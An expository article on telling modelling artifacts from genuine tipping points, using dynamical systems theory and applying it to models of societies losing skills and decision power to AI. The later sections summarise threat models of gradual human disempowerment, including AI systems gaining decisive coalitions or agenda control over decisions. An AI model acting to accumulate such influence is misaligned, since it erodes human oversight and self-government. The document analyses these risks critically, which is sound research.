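# Telling knife-edge artifacts from genuine tipping points in social models

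## Equilibria, basins and bifurcations: what a sharp change in a model can be

Some mathematical models of how a society changes over time behave one way while a certain number stays below a critical value, and quite differently once it passes that value. Such a threshold may correspond to something real, such as the point at which a habit starts to reinforce itself. It may also exist only because the modeller gave the equations an exact form that no society matches. The vocabulary for telling these cases apart comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with change under fixed rules.

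In a model of people who hand over their work to AI, people might keep their own abilities when AI is at 84% of human skill but lose nearly all of them when it is at 86%. Park, Kim and Han (2026) report a more gradual drop in *The enrichment paradox*. In their simulations, human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.594 at an AI capability of 0.85 and to 0.162 at 0.90. They place a critical threshold near 0.85 and argue that a society beyond it could hardly recover. At least five different mechanisms can produce much the same curve, so anyone who has to act on such a result needs to know which one is behind the drop.

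### States, equilibria and basins

The state of a model is the set of quantities that change while the model runs, such as how skilled people are and how much they delegate. A parameter is a number that the modeller holds fixed during a run, such as the capability of the AI. In a parameter sweep, the modeller reruns the model with different parameter values but the same equations. Park and colleagues swept AI capability from 0.50 to 0.99 in 50 steps, with 50 randomised runs at each step.

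An equilibrium is a state that a model stays in once it is there. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, define it as a point at which the rate of change is zero, and they caution that this is different from a balance of forces in mechanics. The model's state can be pictured as the position of a ball on hilly ground, with enough friction that the ball rolls downhill and stops without swinging back and forth. At the bottom of a valley the ball stays put, and it returns after a small nudge, so the equilibrium is stable. A ball balanced on a hilltop also stays put, but the slightest nudge makes it roll away and not return, so that equilibrium is unstable. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of starting positions from which the ball ends up there. Ground with two valleys is bistable, meaning that it has two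 stable equilibria at the same parameter values, and which one the ball occupies depends on its history.

If the state is a single number, the landscape is a line of hills and valleys, and the hilltop between two valleys is the border between their basins. With two numbers, the landscape is a surface, and the lowest crossing between two valleys is a mountain pass, called a saddle. A ball placed on the ridge near the pass rolls down to the pass, while a ball placed slightly to either side of the ridge rolls into the valley on that side. The ridge line through the pass is the boundary between the two basins, called the separatrix. Many models with two variables have no landscape that fits them exactly, but the same terms apply. The equations of Park and colleagues track two variables, capability and delegation. As long as AI capability is below 1, a saddle lies between a state of full capability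 without delegation and a state of full delegation without capability.

An absorbing state is one that a model's rules never allow it to leave. This is stricter than a valley, since a hard enough push will always get a ball out of a valley. If children in a model can learn a language only from living speakers, then zero speakers is an absorbing state. Park and colleagues describe their state of lost capability as near-absorbing because relearning is possible but extremely slow.

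A small change in a parameter usually shifts the valleys only a little, and the ball follows. At certain values, though, the number or stability of the equilibria changes, which is called a bifurcation. The most important kind here is the fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. A valley grows shallower as the hill beside it sinks and moves closer, until the two merge into a slope and the ball rolls into the next valley. *To tip or not to tip*, a June 2026 preprint by Börner and Dijkstra, describes the same event as the stable equilibrium colliding with its basin boundary and disappearing.

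### A worked example: x′ = r + x − x³

One short equation shows all of this. Let x be the state, x′ its rate of change and r a parameter:

x′ = r + x − x³

*Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) uses it to model a single system that can tip. A software package for tipping models includes a closely related model, and the article on that package, *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020), lists ecology, climate science and economics among its uses.

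The equilibria are the values of x at which x′ = 0, so they satisfy r = x³ − x. For r = 0 they are −1, 0 and 1. An equilibrium is stable if the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is negative there, because a small displacement then shrinks. The slope is −2 at −1 and 1, so both are stable, and +1 at 0, which is therefore unstable. In the picture of the ball, the height of the ground at x is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − rx. For r = 0 the ground has two valleys with a hill between them, and changing r tilts it.

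At a fold, a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet, which can happen only where the slope is zero. Setting 1 − 3x² = 0 gives x = ±1/√3, or about ±0.577. Substituting these values into r = x³ − x gives r = ±√(4/27), as Kohler and colleagues write it, or about ±0.385. The model has three equilibria for r between −0.385 and 0.385, and one for r outside that range.

If r starts well below −0.385 and rises slowly, the ball begins in the only valley, on the low side. As r passes −0.385, a second valley opens on the high side, but the ball stays in the low one. At r = 0 it is at −1. At r = 0.385 it has crept up to −0.577, its valley vanishes, and it rolls to 1.155. Lowering r to 0.38 does not bring it back, because the high valley still exists. The ball drops back, from 0.577 to −1.155, only when r reaches −0.385. This is hysteresis, which means that returning the parameter to the value at which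 the jump occurred does not undo the jump. *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks* (2022) traces the same loop in a similar equation, and cites models of ecosystems, ice sheets and ocean circulation that behave this way.

A loop in a graph does not prove hysteresis, because a system that responds slowly lags behind a fast input and traces a loop even if it has only one equilibrium. Börner and Dijkstra point out that a purely linear system, which cannot tip, shows spurious hysteresis for this reason. Faraj Rabbah and Chow (2020), in *The Impact of Equilibria on the Shape of Hysteresis Loops*, require that the loop persist as the input changes ever more slowly. They fed the cubic an input that rose and fell as a sine wave, and the resulting loop met this requirement.

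### Five sources of a sharp change

Suppose that a modeller sweeps a parameter, plots where each run ends, and finds a cliff. The cubic and a few variations on it show what the cliff can be. (The numbers in these variations are own calculations, and none of the works cited reports them.)

A sharp change in a model can be a bifurcation that survives small changes to the equations. Adding a small term, 0.1x², to the cubic moves the folds from ±0.385 to 0.353 and −0.420 but does not remove them. A modeller who got the equation slightly wrong would misplace this threshold but would be right that it exists. Mathematicians call a model structurally stable when small changes to its equations do not alter its qualitative behaviour.

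Other bifurcations exist only for special equations. In x′ = rx − x², the equilibria are 0 and r. At r = 0 they cross and exchange stability, which is called a transcritical bifurcation. This bifurcation depends on zero being an equilibrium for every value of r. Adding a constant of 0.001 to the right-hand side, as a small inflow of newcomers might do in a population model, removes the bifurcation because the two equilibria no longer meet. The general method of adding such missing terms is called unfolding. A result that holds only at an exact parameter value or for an exact form of the equations is a knife-edge result.

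A sharp change can also appear away from any bifurcation. Suppose that every run of the cubic starts at x = −0.2. This point lies in the basin of the low valley when r is below 0.192 and in the basin of the high valley when r is above it. A plot of final states therefore jumps at r = 0.192, half-way to the fold, although both valleys exist on either side of the jump. The jump occurs because the hilltop between the valleys moves past the starting point as r increases. Runs that start at −0.4 jump at r = 0.336 instead. The threshold at 0.192 is real for a society that starts at −0.2, but it reflects the starting point as much as r.

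A response can also be steep but smooth. The equation x′ = r − 0.1x − x³ has a single equilibrium for every r and no bifurcation, but near r = 0 the equilibrium value of x changes ten times as fast as r. In a sweep with steps of 0.1, x would go from −0.28 at r = −0.05 to 0.28 at r = 0.05, which looks like a jump on a coarse plot. Any smooth S-shaped curve has a steepest point, so finding one is weak evidence of a bifurcation. Park and colleagues locate their threshold of 0.85 at the steepest point, where simulated capability falls fastest.

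Finally, the rules of the simulation can produce the change by themselves. If we set r = 0 in the cubic and multiply the right-hand side by a speed k, then k affects only how fast x moves, not where it ends, so the equation has no threshold in k. But a computer has to advance in steps. With a step length of 1, the simulated x settles at an equilibrium when k is below 1 and alternates forever between two values when k is just above 1. A sweep over k would therefore show a sudden loss of stability caused by the step length. Hard cut-offs, rounding, and the order in which simulated people take their turns can have similar effects. The danger is greatest in agent-based models, which follow many individuals under explicit rules and seldom come with equations to check against. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) classifies such problems and proposes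 checks for the stages of building and testing a model.

For someone who has to decide what to do, the five cases differ a good deal:

| Source of the sharp change | What it means for a decision |
|---|---|
| A bifurcation that survives small changes to the equations | If the model is roughly right there is a threshold to stay clear of, at a wide margin because its exact place is uncertain; if it is a fold, stepping back just below it will not undo the jump. |
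| A bifurcation that exists only for special equations | The threshold deserves weight only if there is a separate reason to believe that society obeys the special form. |
| A fixed starting point that falls into another basin | Changing present conditions can avert the bad outcome even if nobody can control the parameter. |
| A steep but smooth response | Gradual correction works, since each step back recovers what the last step forward cost. |
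| A product of the simulation's rules | Policy should wait until the modeller has removed the rule or shown that real people follow it. |

### What counts as a tipping point

All of these are commonly called "tipping points", a term that began in social science. Bramson (2008), in *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*, credits it to Morton Grodzins, who in 1957 used it for the share of non-white residents at which white residents started to leave a neighbourhood in large numbers. By 2008, according to Bramson, the term could mean a threshold, an event that brings about an outcome, the time of that event, or the conditions to which a system is most sensitive.

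Abrams, Pereira and colleagues make the broadest recent attempt at a common definition in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), a synthesis across the natural and social sciences. They define a tipping point by three properties. Self-reinforcing feedback means that a change causes further change in the same direction, with each unit of change producing at least one more. Threshold behaviour means that a small extra change in conditions sets off a large, qualitative shift. Persistence means that the system does not go back on its own when conditions return to what they were at the moment of tipping, though outsiders may be able to force it back. They chose "persistence" over "irreversibility" because it comes in degrees, from ice sheets that would take millennia to regrow to a messaging platform whose users can agree to leave.

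The cubic has all three properties. Its feedback is self-reinforcing where the slope 1 − 3x² is positive, between −0.577 and 0.577, the folds are its thresholds, and the hysteresis loop provides persistence. Where a property is weak or missing, Abrams and colleagues call the change an important transition rather than a tipping point. The spread of smartphones had strong network feedback and considerable lock-in, but in their judgement it had no sharp threshold, so it does not qualify. A steep but smooth curve does not meet this standard either, because it lacks persistence. Börner and Dijkstra are more lenient. They define tipping as a persistent nonlinear transition driven by self-amplifying feedback, but by persistent they mean that the system settles into a distinct regime for a while. They allow that a system with a single equilibrium may tip and later return.

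Abrams and colleagues also object to quoting a threshold as a single number. Whether electric cars take off depends on their price, charging stations, battery range, what the neighbours drive, subsidies and the price of petrol. With six parameters, the threshold is a surface in six-dimensional space, and a critical price holds only for stated values of the other five. The same caution applies to a critical AI capability of 0.85.

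A system can tip without reaching a fold. Abrams and colleagues distinguish tipping by bifurcation from tipping by noise, in which random shocks push the system over the basin boundary, and from tipping by rate, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving equilibrium. The first two often work together. In the cubic at r = 0.3, still short of the fold, the hill that holds the ball in the low valley is only a tenth as high as it was at r = 0 (own calculation), so a much smaller shock can push the ball over it.

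Much of the remaining confusion comes from using one term for both the threshold and the event. Börner and Dijkstra observe that "tipping point" originally meant mostly the threshold and now often means the transition itself, and that the two need not coincide in time. Suppose r in the cubic has long been 0.3, with x at rest at −0.786, and then rises to 0.395, just past the fold. The low valley disappears, but the slope that replaces it is so gentle that x takes about 19 units of time to reach −0.339, the position of the hilltop at r = 0.3 (own calculation). At r = 0.3, a small disturbance would have faded in about one unit. If r returns to 0.3 before x gets that far, x slides back to −0.786, and the model has crossed its threshold without a tipping event.

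## The case that societies tip into lasting dependence on AI

The case starts from a verbal argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need people in order to work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the people who make things are largely the people who buy them. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this second, implicit kind of influence is hard to see because nobody has ever lived in an economy without it.

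If AI does the work people do now, wages stop being the main way money reaches them. Consumers then have less to spend, and strikes lose their force because employers can use AI instead. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Past governments have done terrible things to their people, but they still relied on them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove even this limit.

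Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might not stop the process after noticing it. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not. When workers and firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill, which makes that outcome more likely. The separate systems also weaken each other. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that profit from replacing workers can use their new wealth to influence the law and public opinion. People might stay comfortable, with incomes from capital or a basic income, and still lose their say over what the economy does. In a worse case, they can no longer afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss of influence "effectively irreversible".

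This argument doesn't require a sharp threshold. It includes self-reinforcing feedback and persistence, in the terms Abrams and colleagues use for tipping points, but the change itself could be smooth throughout. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds a threshold. Institutions that rush from one visible crisis to the next lose the analysts who could plan ahead, and once their capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it would have to compete for money with AI systems that already run things. In Sahoo's simulations, the usual safeguards only delay the point of no return from 15–20 years away to 25–35 years away.

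### Two equations for capability and delegation

Park and colleagues wanted to derive an irreversible loss of ability from assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute. They took the idea from biology. *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, descends from ancestors with about 4,300 genes and has about 580 left, because the aphid provides what the missing genes used to provide. The bacterium cannot get them back. For human skills, Park and colleagues assume that learning requires some existing capability (nobody learns calculus without algebra), that learning requires practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. They call these assumptions axioms and build them into an equation for the rate of change of human capability H:

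H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign describes learning, and α sets its speed. The factor H + ε makes people who already know something learn faster, and 1 − H slows them down as they approach mastery. D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, so 1 − D is the share they still do themselves and can learn from. The constant ε = 0.01 stands for what schools and training can achieve with people who start from nothing. Without it, a population at H = 0 could never learn again. Even with it, such a population learns about 25 times more slowly than one at H = 0.5 when neither delegates anything (own calculation).

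The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, at a rate set by β. People forget faster the more capability they have and the more they delegate. High capability is hard to maintain because people near mastery have little left to learn, so learning offsets little of the forgetting. If α and β are equal, a population at H = 0.5 can delegate a third of its tasks without losing capability. At H = 0.8 it can delegate only about 17%, and at 0.9 about 9% (own calculations).

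A second equation describes how much people delegate:

D′ = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the capability of the AI. If K is greater than H, the AI is better at the work than people are, and delegation grows. If H is greater, people take tasks back. The parameter γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The other term represents peer pressure, which has strength δ and depends on D̄, the average level of delegation in the population. If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D. Both terms contain D(1 − D), which makes delegation change slowly when rare or nearly complete, and not at all when D is 0 or 1.

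Peer pressure may lead people to start delegating work that they do better than the AI. Suppose that K is 0.85 and that γ and δ are equal. Delegation by fully skilled people (H = 1) then grows only if they already delegate more than 15% of their tasks. If their capability slips to 0.9, this threshold falls to 5%, and below 0.85, delegation grows from any positive level (own calculations). So delegation causes forgetting, which makes delegation more attractive, and this is the self-reinforcing feedback in the verbal argument.

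### Autonomy, dependence and the saddle between them

Park and colleagues call the stable equilibrium at H = 1 and D = 0 the autonomous state, and the one at H = 0 and D = 1 the dependent state. A population with no skill and no AI use, at H = 0 and D = 0, does not stay there, because the slightest ability grows through practice and the slightest delegation spreads.

The dependent state is stable for every positive value of the parameters. If a few people start to practise again, they gain almost nothing because they have so little skill to build on, while the large gap between K and H draws them back to the AI. This trap arises because the learning term multiplies H + ε by 1 − D, so hardly any learning takes place when both factors are small. Park and colleagues stress that they did not assume the trap.

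The autonomous state is stable only while K is below 1. Near that state, a small amount of delegation shrinks at the rate γ(1 − K), so the pull back towards autonomy weakens as AI improves. The saddle between the two stable states also moves closer to the autonomous one. With α = β, γ = δ and ε omitted, it lies at H = 0.72 and D = 0.22 when K is 0.5, at H = 0.92 and D = 0.07 when K is 0.85, and at H = 0.995 and D = 0.005 when K is 0.99 (own calculations). A society near full capability could therefore absorb a fairly large disturbance at K = 0.5, but hardly any at K = 0.99.

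At K = 1 the saddle reaches the autonomous state, and the two exchange stability in a transcritical bifurcation. For K above 1 the saddle would lie outside the range of possible values of H and D, and every society that delegated anything would end up in the dependent state. In the equations, the danger grows steadily as K approaches 1, but the autonomous state remains stable until AI matches a fully capable human.

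Park and colleagues named the result after the paradox of enrichment, which the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig described in 1971. In some models of predators and prey, a richer food supply for the prey destabilises the system. Here the resource is AI. As it improves, people have more reason to delegate, and the more they delegate, the faster they lose their skills.

### The simulated collapse

The threshold at 0.85 comes from an agent-based version of the model, which follows 100 people, each with their own H and D. At each step, a person delegates with probability D. Those who delegate lose some capability and those who do the work themselves gain some, with a little random noise in both changes. Each person then adjusts their D based on the gap between the AI's capability and their own, and on what everyone else does. In 5% of the steps, on average, the AI fails and everyone has to work without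 it.

Everyone starts with a capability near 0.8 and a delegation share near 0.1. Each run lasts 200 steps. Park and colleagues first used 100, but some runs with capable AI needed more than 150 to settle. They count the average capability over the last 20 steps as the equilibrium. The setup also includes scope, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can take on. They set it at 0.7 to reflect current systems, but it does not appear in the two equations.

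Final capability falls from 0.162 at K = 0.90 to 0.045 at K = 0.95. The curve is steepest at K* of about 0.85, where raising K by 0.01 lowers final capability by about 0.12. Park and colleagues attribute the gap between K* and the bifurcation at K = 1 to random fluctuations that carry people across the separatrix early. When they reran the simulation with forgetting rates from 0.01 to 0.10, K* stayed between 0.825 and 0.915, and changing learning speed, peer pressure and scope gave a similar range. They conclude that the threshold is not a numerical artifact and that any system with this kind of learning and forgetting has such a threshold. If they are right, it matters a great deal that recent AI models score above 0.85 on the paper's benchmark-based estimate of K.

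In a further set of simulations, which included the replacement of older people by younger ones, unreliable AI turned out to be better for human skill than reliable AI. At K = 0.9, capability ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed, and at 0.346 if it failed a quarter of the time, because each failure forced people to practise. Deliberate practice had a similar effect:

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI, at K = 0.9 | Final capability |
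|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Each further 10 percentage points of practice adds more to final capability than the last, up to 30%, and the step from 30% to 40% adds about as much as the step from 20% to 30%. A rule of one working day a week without AI corresponds to the 20% row and nearly doubles final capability compared with no rule. People still keep less than a third of their full ability, so even if the model is right, the rule would soften the collapse but not prevent it.

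One objection is that people have given up skills before without disaster. Pocket calculators are better at arithmetic than almost anyone, yet mathematics survived them. Park and colleagues answer that a calculator covers about 1% of cognitive tasks, whereas AI may cover 80%, and that there was little peer pressure to use calculators. On their account, a nearly perfect machine can be harmless if it does only one narrow task.

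Economists might also object that people who hand over one task have more time to become good at another. Park and colleagues examined this by building a version with two skills and limited time. When AI was good at only one skill, people who spent all the time they saved on the other ended up slightly more capable overall. Once AI was good at both, both skills collapsed however people divided their time. In this version, specialising delays the loss only while AI is still bad at one of the skills.

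Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots who relied on automated tools, and they fitted the model to school test results from 15 countries. They write that this evidence is about how quickly skills decay, and does not yet show whether there are two stable states or a critical threshold. Until long-term studies test those predictions, they regard K* as "a model-derived hypothesis". It would gain support if human capability dropped suddenly as AI improved, and if people who had lost a skill failed to regain it after the AI was gone.

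### Dependence that spreads from person to person

Peer pressure is one of several ingredients in the model of Park and colleagues, but social spread is central to *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), by Ricard Solé, Michael Levin and seven co-authors. In their model, people catch the use of language models from each other, and a person can be uncoupled, coupled or persistently dependent. According to a summary in Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026), an uncoupled person does not use language models regularly, a coupled person does but could still stop, and a dependent person has lost the skill that the language model replaced.

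Three processes determine how many people are in each group. Users pass the habit on (transmission), some of them give it up (recovery), and widespread use strengthens the habit (collective reinforcement). Solé and colleagues find that together these processes can produce tipping points and lock a society into the technology. Beyond a critical threshold, a small increase in use can rapidly shift the whole population towards dependence, with an abrupt loss of cognitive competence.

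The role of collective reinforcement is easiest to see in a simple contagion model with invented numbers (an illustration made for this purpose, not the equations of Solé and colleagues). Let x be the share of people who use AI. Users give it up at rate 1 and win over non-users at rate b:

x′ = bx(1 − x) − x

If b is below 1, users quit faster than they recruit, and the habit dies out. If b is slightly above 1, the habit survives among a few people. At b = 1.1, for example, about 9% of the population use AI. Use therefore changes gradually as b crosses the threshold at 1, and lowering b again reverses the change.

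Suppose that AI becomes harder to avoid as more people use it, so that the recruitment rate is b + 3x instead of b. When b rises past 1, the share of users jumps to about two thirds instead of rising gradually from zero. Lowering b to just below 1 does not reverse this, because the high level of use sustains itself until b falls to about 0.46. Between these two values, the outcome depends on how many people already use AI. At b = 0.8, for example, AI use dies out if it starts below about 11% of the population and grows to about 63% if it starts above that. Near this boundary, a few extra users determine the outcome for the whole population, much as Solé and colleagues describe.

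The contagion model also suggests remedies. Solé and colleagues use "cognitive immunization" to mean reducing transmission and making it easier for users of the technology to go back. A society might delay introducing AI in schools, or preserve times when people practise a skill without it. As with Park and colleagues, practice helps more while people can still do the work. The model from Solé and colleagues is theoretical, and its transitions are not based on measurements of how real users move between the three groups.

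A society could also lose knowledge without any contagion. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) observe that a good decision usually requires both general knowledge that a community shares and particular knowledge of one's own situation. People who study a problem for their own benefit also add to the shared knowledge. If an AI agent gives them good answers anyway, they have less reason to study, and the shared knowledge shrinks. Each person benefits from using the AI, at least at first, but everyone loses shared knowledge that no one has enough reason to maintain.

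The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research describes a "sweet spot" for AI accuracy. Moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit because it helps people without making their own efforts pointless. With very accurate AI, the damage to general knowledge outweighs the help, and the decline can have a tipping point because a community has to keep learning to maintain what it knows. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, but it matters to the case because economists starting from incentives arrive at a danger similar to the one Park and colleagues derive from forgetting. In both models, very good AI harms human knowledge more than mediocre AI does.

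### An end state defined by coalitions

People can keep all their skills and still lose control if they no longer make the decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this loss with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether people or AI systems belong to them.

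A committee of nine that decides by simple majority shows how such a measure behaves (example and numbers calculated for this report). Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are 126 ways to choose them. All 126 coalitions are purely human if every member is a person, but only 56 are if an AI system takes one seat. With two AI members the number falls to 21, with three to 6 and with four to 1. Once AI systems hold five seats, no purely human coalition remains, and the AI systems can decide every vote by themselves. More than half of the purely human coalitions disappear when the first AI system joins, while people still hold eight of the nine seats and probably see no reason to worry.

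Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. In a second route, which they call disenfranchisement, people drop out of decisions that a machine now makes. A third is agenda control, in which AI systems have no vote but determine which options the voters see, and people cannot miss an option they never knew about. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that he considers agenda control the most subtle of the three.

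Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of the process precisely, as one in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This condition alone would also fit a human dictator or a junta, since it describes how concentrated power has become, while the coalition's composition shows who holds it. With this definition, one can ask how far a government or company is from the end state, and whether that distance is shrinking faster than before.

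A tipping point also needs a rule for how the present state drives the next change. In the model of Park and colleagues, low capability leads to more delegation, which lowers capability further. A comparable rule for coalitions might be that committees with more AI members admit the next one more quickly. Without such a rule, nine seats could pass to AI systems one at a time, at a steady pace, and the committee could vote to take one back at any point.

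Boudreaux gives three reasons why a society might not be able to take its seats back from AI systems. The systems would by then be in charge and would have to agree. People might no longer have the skills to govern without them. Removing AI from all the institutions that had come to rely on it would be costly and complicated. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Boudreaux makes the case in words rather than equations, and the reasons concern the difficulty of reversing the end state more than how fast a society reaches it. Of the three, Park and colleagues have written an equation only for the loss of skills.

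Moon and Boudreaux's advice does not depend on finding the threshold. They recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions wherever the stakes are high, as in elections, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check from time to time whether they could still restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise needed to do so.

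## The case for trusting only results that survive small changes to the equations

When Park and colleagues tested their threshold, they varied the numbers in the model but kept the form of the equations. Many mathematicians and economists would want to vary the form as well, because no social model has exactly the right form. A population model may leave out a few migrants, and a learning model may leave out what people pick up by accident. Each omission is a small missing term, so the equations on paper are at best close to the true ones. If a conclusion holds for the equations on paper but fails for others arbitrarily close to them, then evidence that the model is nearly right does not support the conclusion.

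Robert Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true", and that the skill lies in simplifying so that the final results hardly depend on the simplifications. He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions depend on it sensitively. A crucial assumption has to be reasonably realistic, and if it is doubtful, so are the results that rest on it.

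### Rough systems

Two Soviet mathematicians, Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin, had already given the idea a precise form in a short note of 1937. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, reproduce their definition. It concerns a model with two variables,

x′ = P(x, y), y′ = Q(x, y),

on a disc whose edge every path crosses inwards. Someone now adds a small term p(x, y) to the first equation and q(x, y) to the second. Andronov and Pontryagin called the original system rough if it meets the following condition. For any tolerance ε, however small, there is a limit δ such that, whenever p, q and their slopes stay below δ, a continuous deformation of the disc turns the old paths into the new ones and moves no point by more than ε. Equilibria may shift and paths may bend, but none of them appears, disappears or changes its character. The name "structurally stable" dates from 1949,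 when Solomon Lefschetz directed the English translation of a book that Andronov had written with Semyon Khaikin.

The condition on slopes matters because a tiny term can still be steep. The equation x′ = −x has one equilibrium, at 0. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) changes x′ by at most 0.01, yet the new equation has seven equilibria (own calculation). The added term's slope reaches 10, so it does not count as a small change under the definition. Rules with sharp cut-offs, such as a benefit that stops at a certain income, are steep in the same way, so a model that omits one may be less accurate than it appears.

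Nobody can test every small change, but Andronov and Pontryagin found that two checks are enough. Every equilibrium and closed cycle must be hyperbolic, which means that small disturbances grow or shrink exponentially. Also, no path may run from one saddle to another, because the slightest change to the equations can break that connection. An equation with one variable passes if the slope is nonzero at every equilibrium. The cubic x′ = r + x − x³ passes for every r except the two values where folds occur.

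The best-known model that fails is the predator-prey model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed in the 1920s. In its simplest form, with x for prey and y for predators,

x′ = x(1 − y), y′ = y(x − 1).

Prey multiply when predators are few, predators multiply when prey are plentiful, and the two populations rise and fall in turn. The cycles never fade, and their size depends only on where the populations start. A small disturbance from the equilibrium at x = y = 1 neither grows nor shrinks, so the equilibrium is not hyperbolic.

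If prey also compete slightly with each other for food, so that x′ = x(1 − 0.01x − y), the swings lose half their size about every 22 cycles, and the populations settle at x = 1 and y = 0.99. If large herds are instead slightly safer than small ones, so that the sign of 0.01x is positive, the swings grow without end (own calculations). The swings fade or grow in this way however small the added number is. They stay the same size only if that number is exactly zero, and no real population meets that condition.

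Changing the numbers would never have revealed this. The general version of the model has four parameters (prey growth, capture rate, predator deaths and what predators gain from eating), and the cycles are endless whenever all four are positive. A modeller could rerun it with thousands of combinations and conclude that the result was robust. The reruns by Park and colleagues have the same weakness, whether or not their threshold would survive a change in the form of the equations. A biologist who only wants to predict the next two peaks can still safely use the model, because such a slow decay hardly shows in two cycles, but the claim about the long run fails.

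It is reasonable to ask for full structural stability in models with two variables on a disc, because Maurício Peixoto proved in 1959 that an arbitrarily small change can make any such system structurally stable. Steve Smale showed in 1966 that some systems with more variables have no structurally stable system near them, so a strict demand for structural stability would exclude entire families of models. A modeller can still ask for something weaker, such as that the number and stability of the equilibria survive small changes.

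### Unfolding a bifurcation

A model at a bifurcation is never structurally stable, since the slightest change of parameter alters its behaviour. What matters for a threshold is whether a small extra term moves the bifurcation or replaces it with something else, and unfolding is the way to find out. (The numbers in this part and the next are own calculations.)

The simplest equation with a fold is x′ = m − x². For positive m it has a stable equilibrium at √m and an unstable one at −√m, and they meet at m = 0. Suppose the modeller overlooked a term 0.1x. Completing the square gives

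x′ = m + 0.1x − x² = (m + 0.0025) − (x − 0.05)²,

which is the old equation with both x and m slightly shifted. The fold now occurs at m = −0.0025 instead of 0. A forgotten constant of 0.01 would move it to m = −0.01. In either case the threshold survives, at nearly the same place.

The transcritical bifurcation fares worse. Let x be the size of a population, m its birth rate minus its death rate, and −x² the effect of crowding. Adding a constant n for people who arrive or leave each year gives

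x′ = mx − x² + n.

The equilibria are (m ± √(m² + 4n))/2, and the one with the plus sign is stable. Without migration, the population dies out if m is negative and settles at x = m if m is positive. The table shows the stable equilibrium for a few values of m:

| m | n = 0 | n = 0.01 | n = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.03 | population dies out |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | population dies out |
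| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | population dies out |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With n = 0.01, the number under the root is never less than 0.04, so the two equilibria never meet. The population rises smoothly as m increases, and there is no value of m at which anything switches. With n = −0.01, the number under the root is negative for m between −0.2 and 0.2, and the equation has no equilibrium there at all. As m falls towards 0.2, the population shrinks to 0.1, and then its equilibrium vanishes in a fold and it collapses. (For m below −0.2 the formula gives equilibria again, but at negative values of x, which no population can have.)

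So a small inflow removes the threshold, while an equally small outflow turns a gradual decline into a sudden collapse. The collapse also comes early, at m = 0.2 instead of 0, a shift 20 times as large as the omitted term. In general the shift is 2√|n|, so even an outflow of 0.0001 would move the threshold by 0.02. A modeller who reports a threshold at m = 0 from x′ = mx − x² has therefore shown little about a population unless there is a reason why nobody can join or leave it.

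A pitchfork bifurcation depends on symmetry. Suppose a society can adopt either of two equally good conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right. Let x be positive if most people follow one and negative if most follow the other, and let m measure the pressure to conform. In x′ = mx − x³, people stay evenly divided while m is negative. When m rises above zero, the even division becomes unstable and two stable equilibria branch off from it, at √m and −√m. The society ends up in one of them by chance.

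Now give one convention a slight advantage, h:

x′ = mx − x³ + h.

With h = 0.01, a society that starts out almost evenly divided moves smoothly towards the better convention as m grows, from x = 0.02 at m = −0.5 to 0.22 at m = 0 and 0.72 at m = 0.5. It never reaches a point where chance decides. The worse convention becomes a stable equilibrium only when m exceeds 3(h/2)^(2/3), or about 0.088, and it appears through a fold, away from the society's path. A society that already follows the worse convention will still keep to it for any m above that value. Lock-in therefore survives the change, but the evenly balanced moment of choice that a historian might look for does not, because it is a product of the symmetry.

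### Counting coincidences

The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of independent conditions it requires. A fold requires only one, a slope of zero at an equilibrium, so varying a single parameter is usually enough to produce it. Someone who walks across a field will likewise cross the fence that divides it, but is unlikely to step on one particular pebble, which is like a bifurcation of higher codimension.

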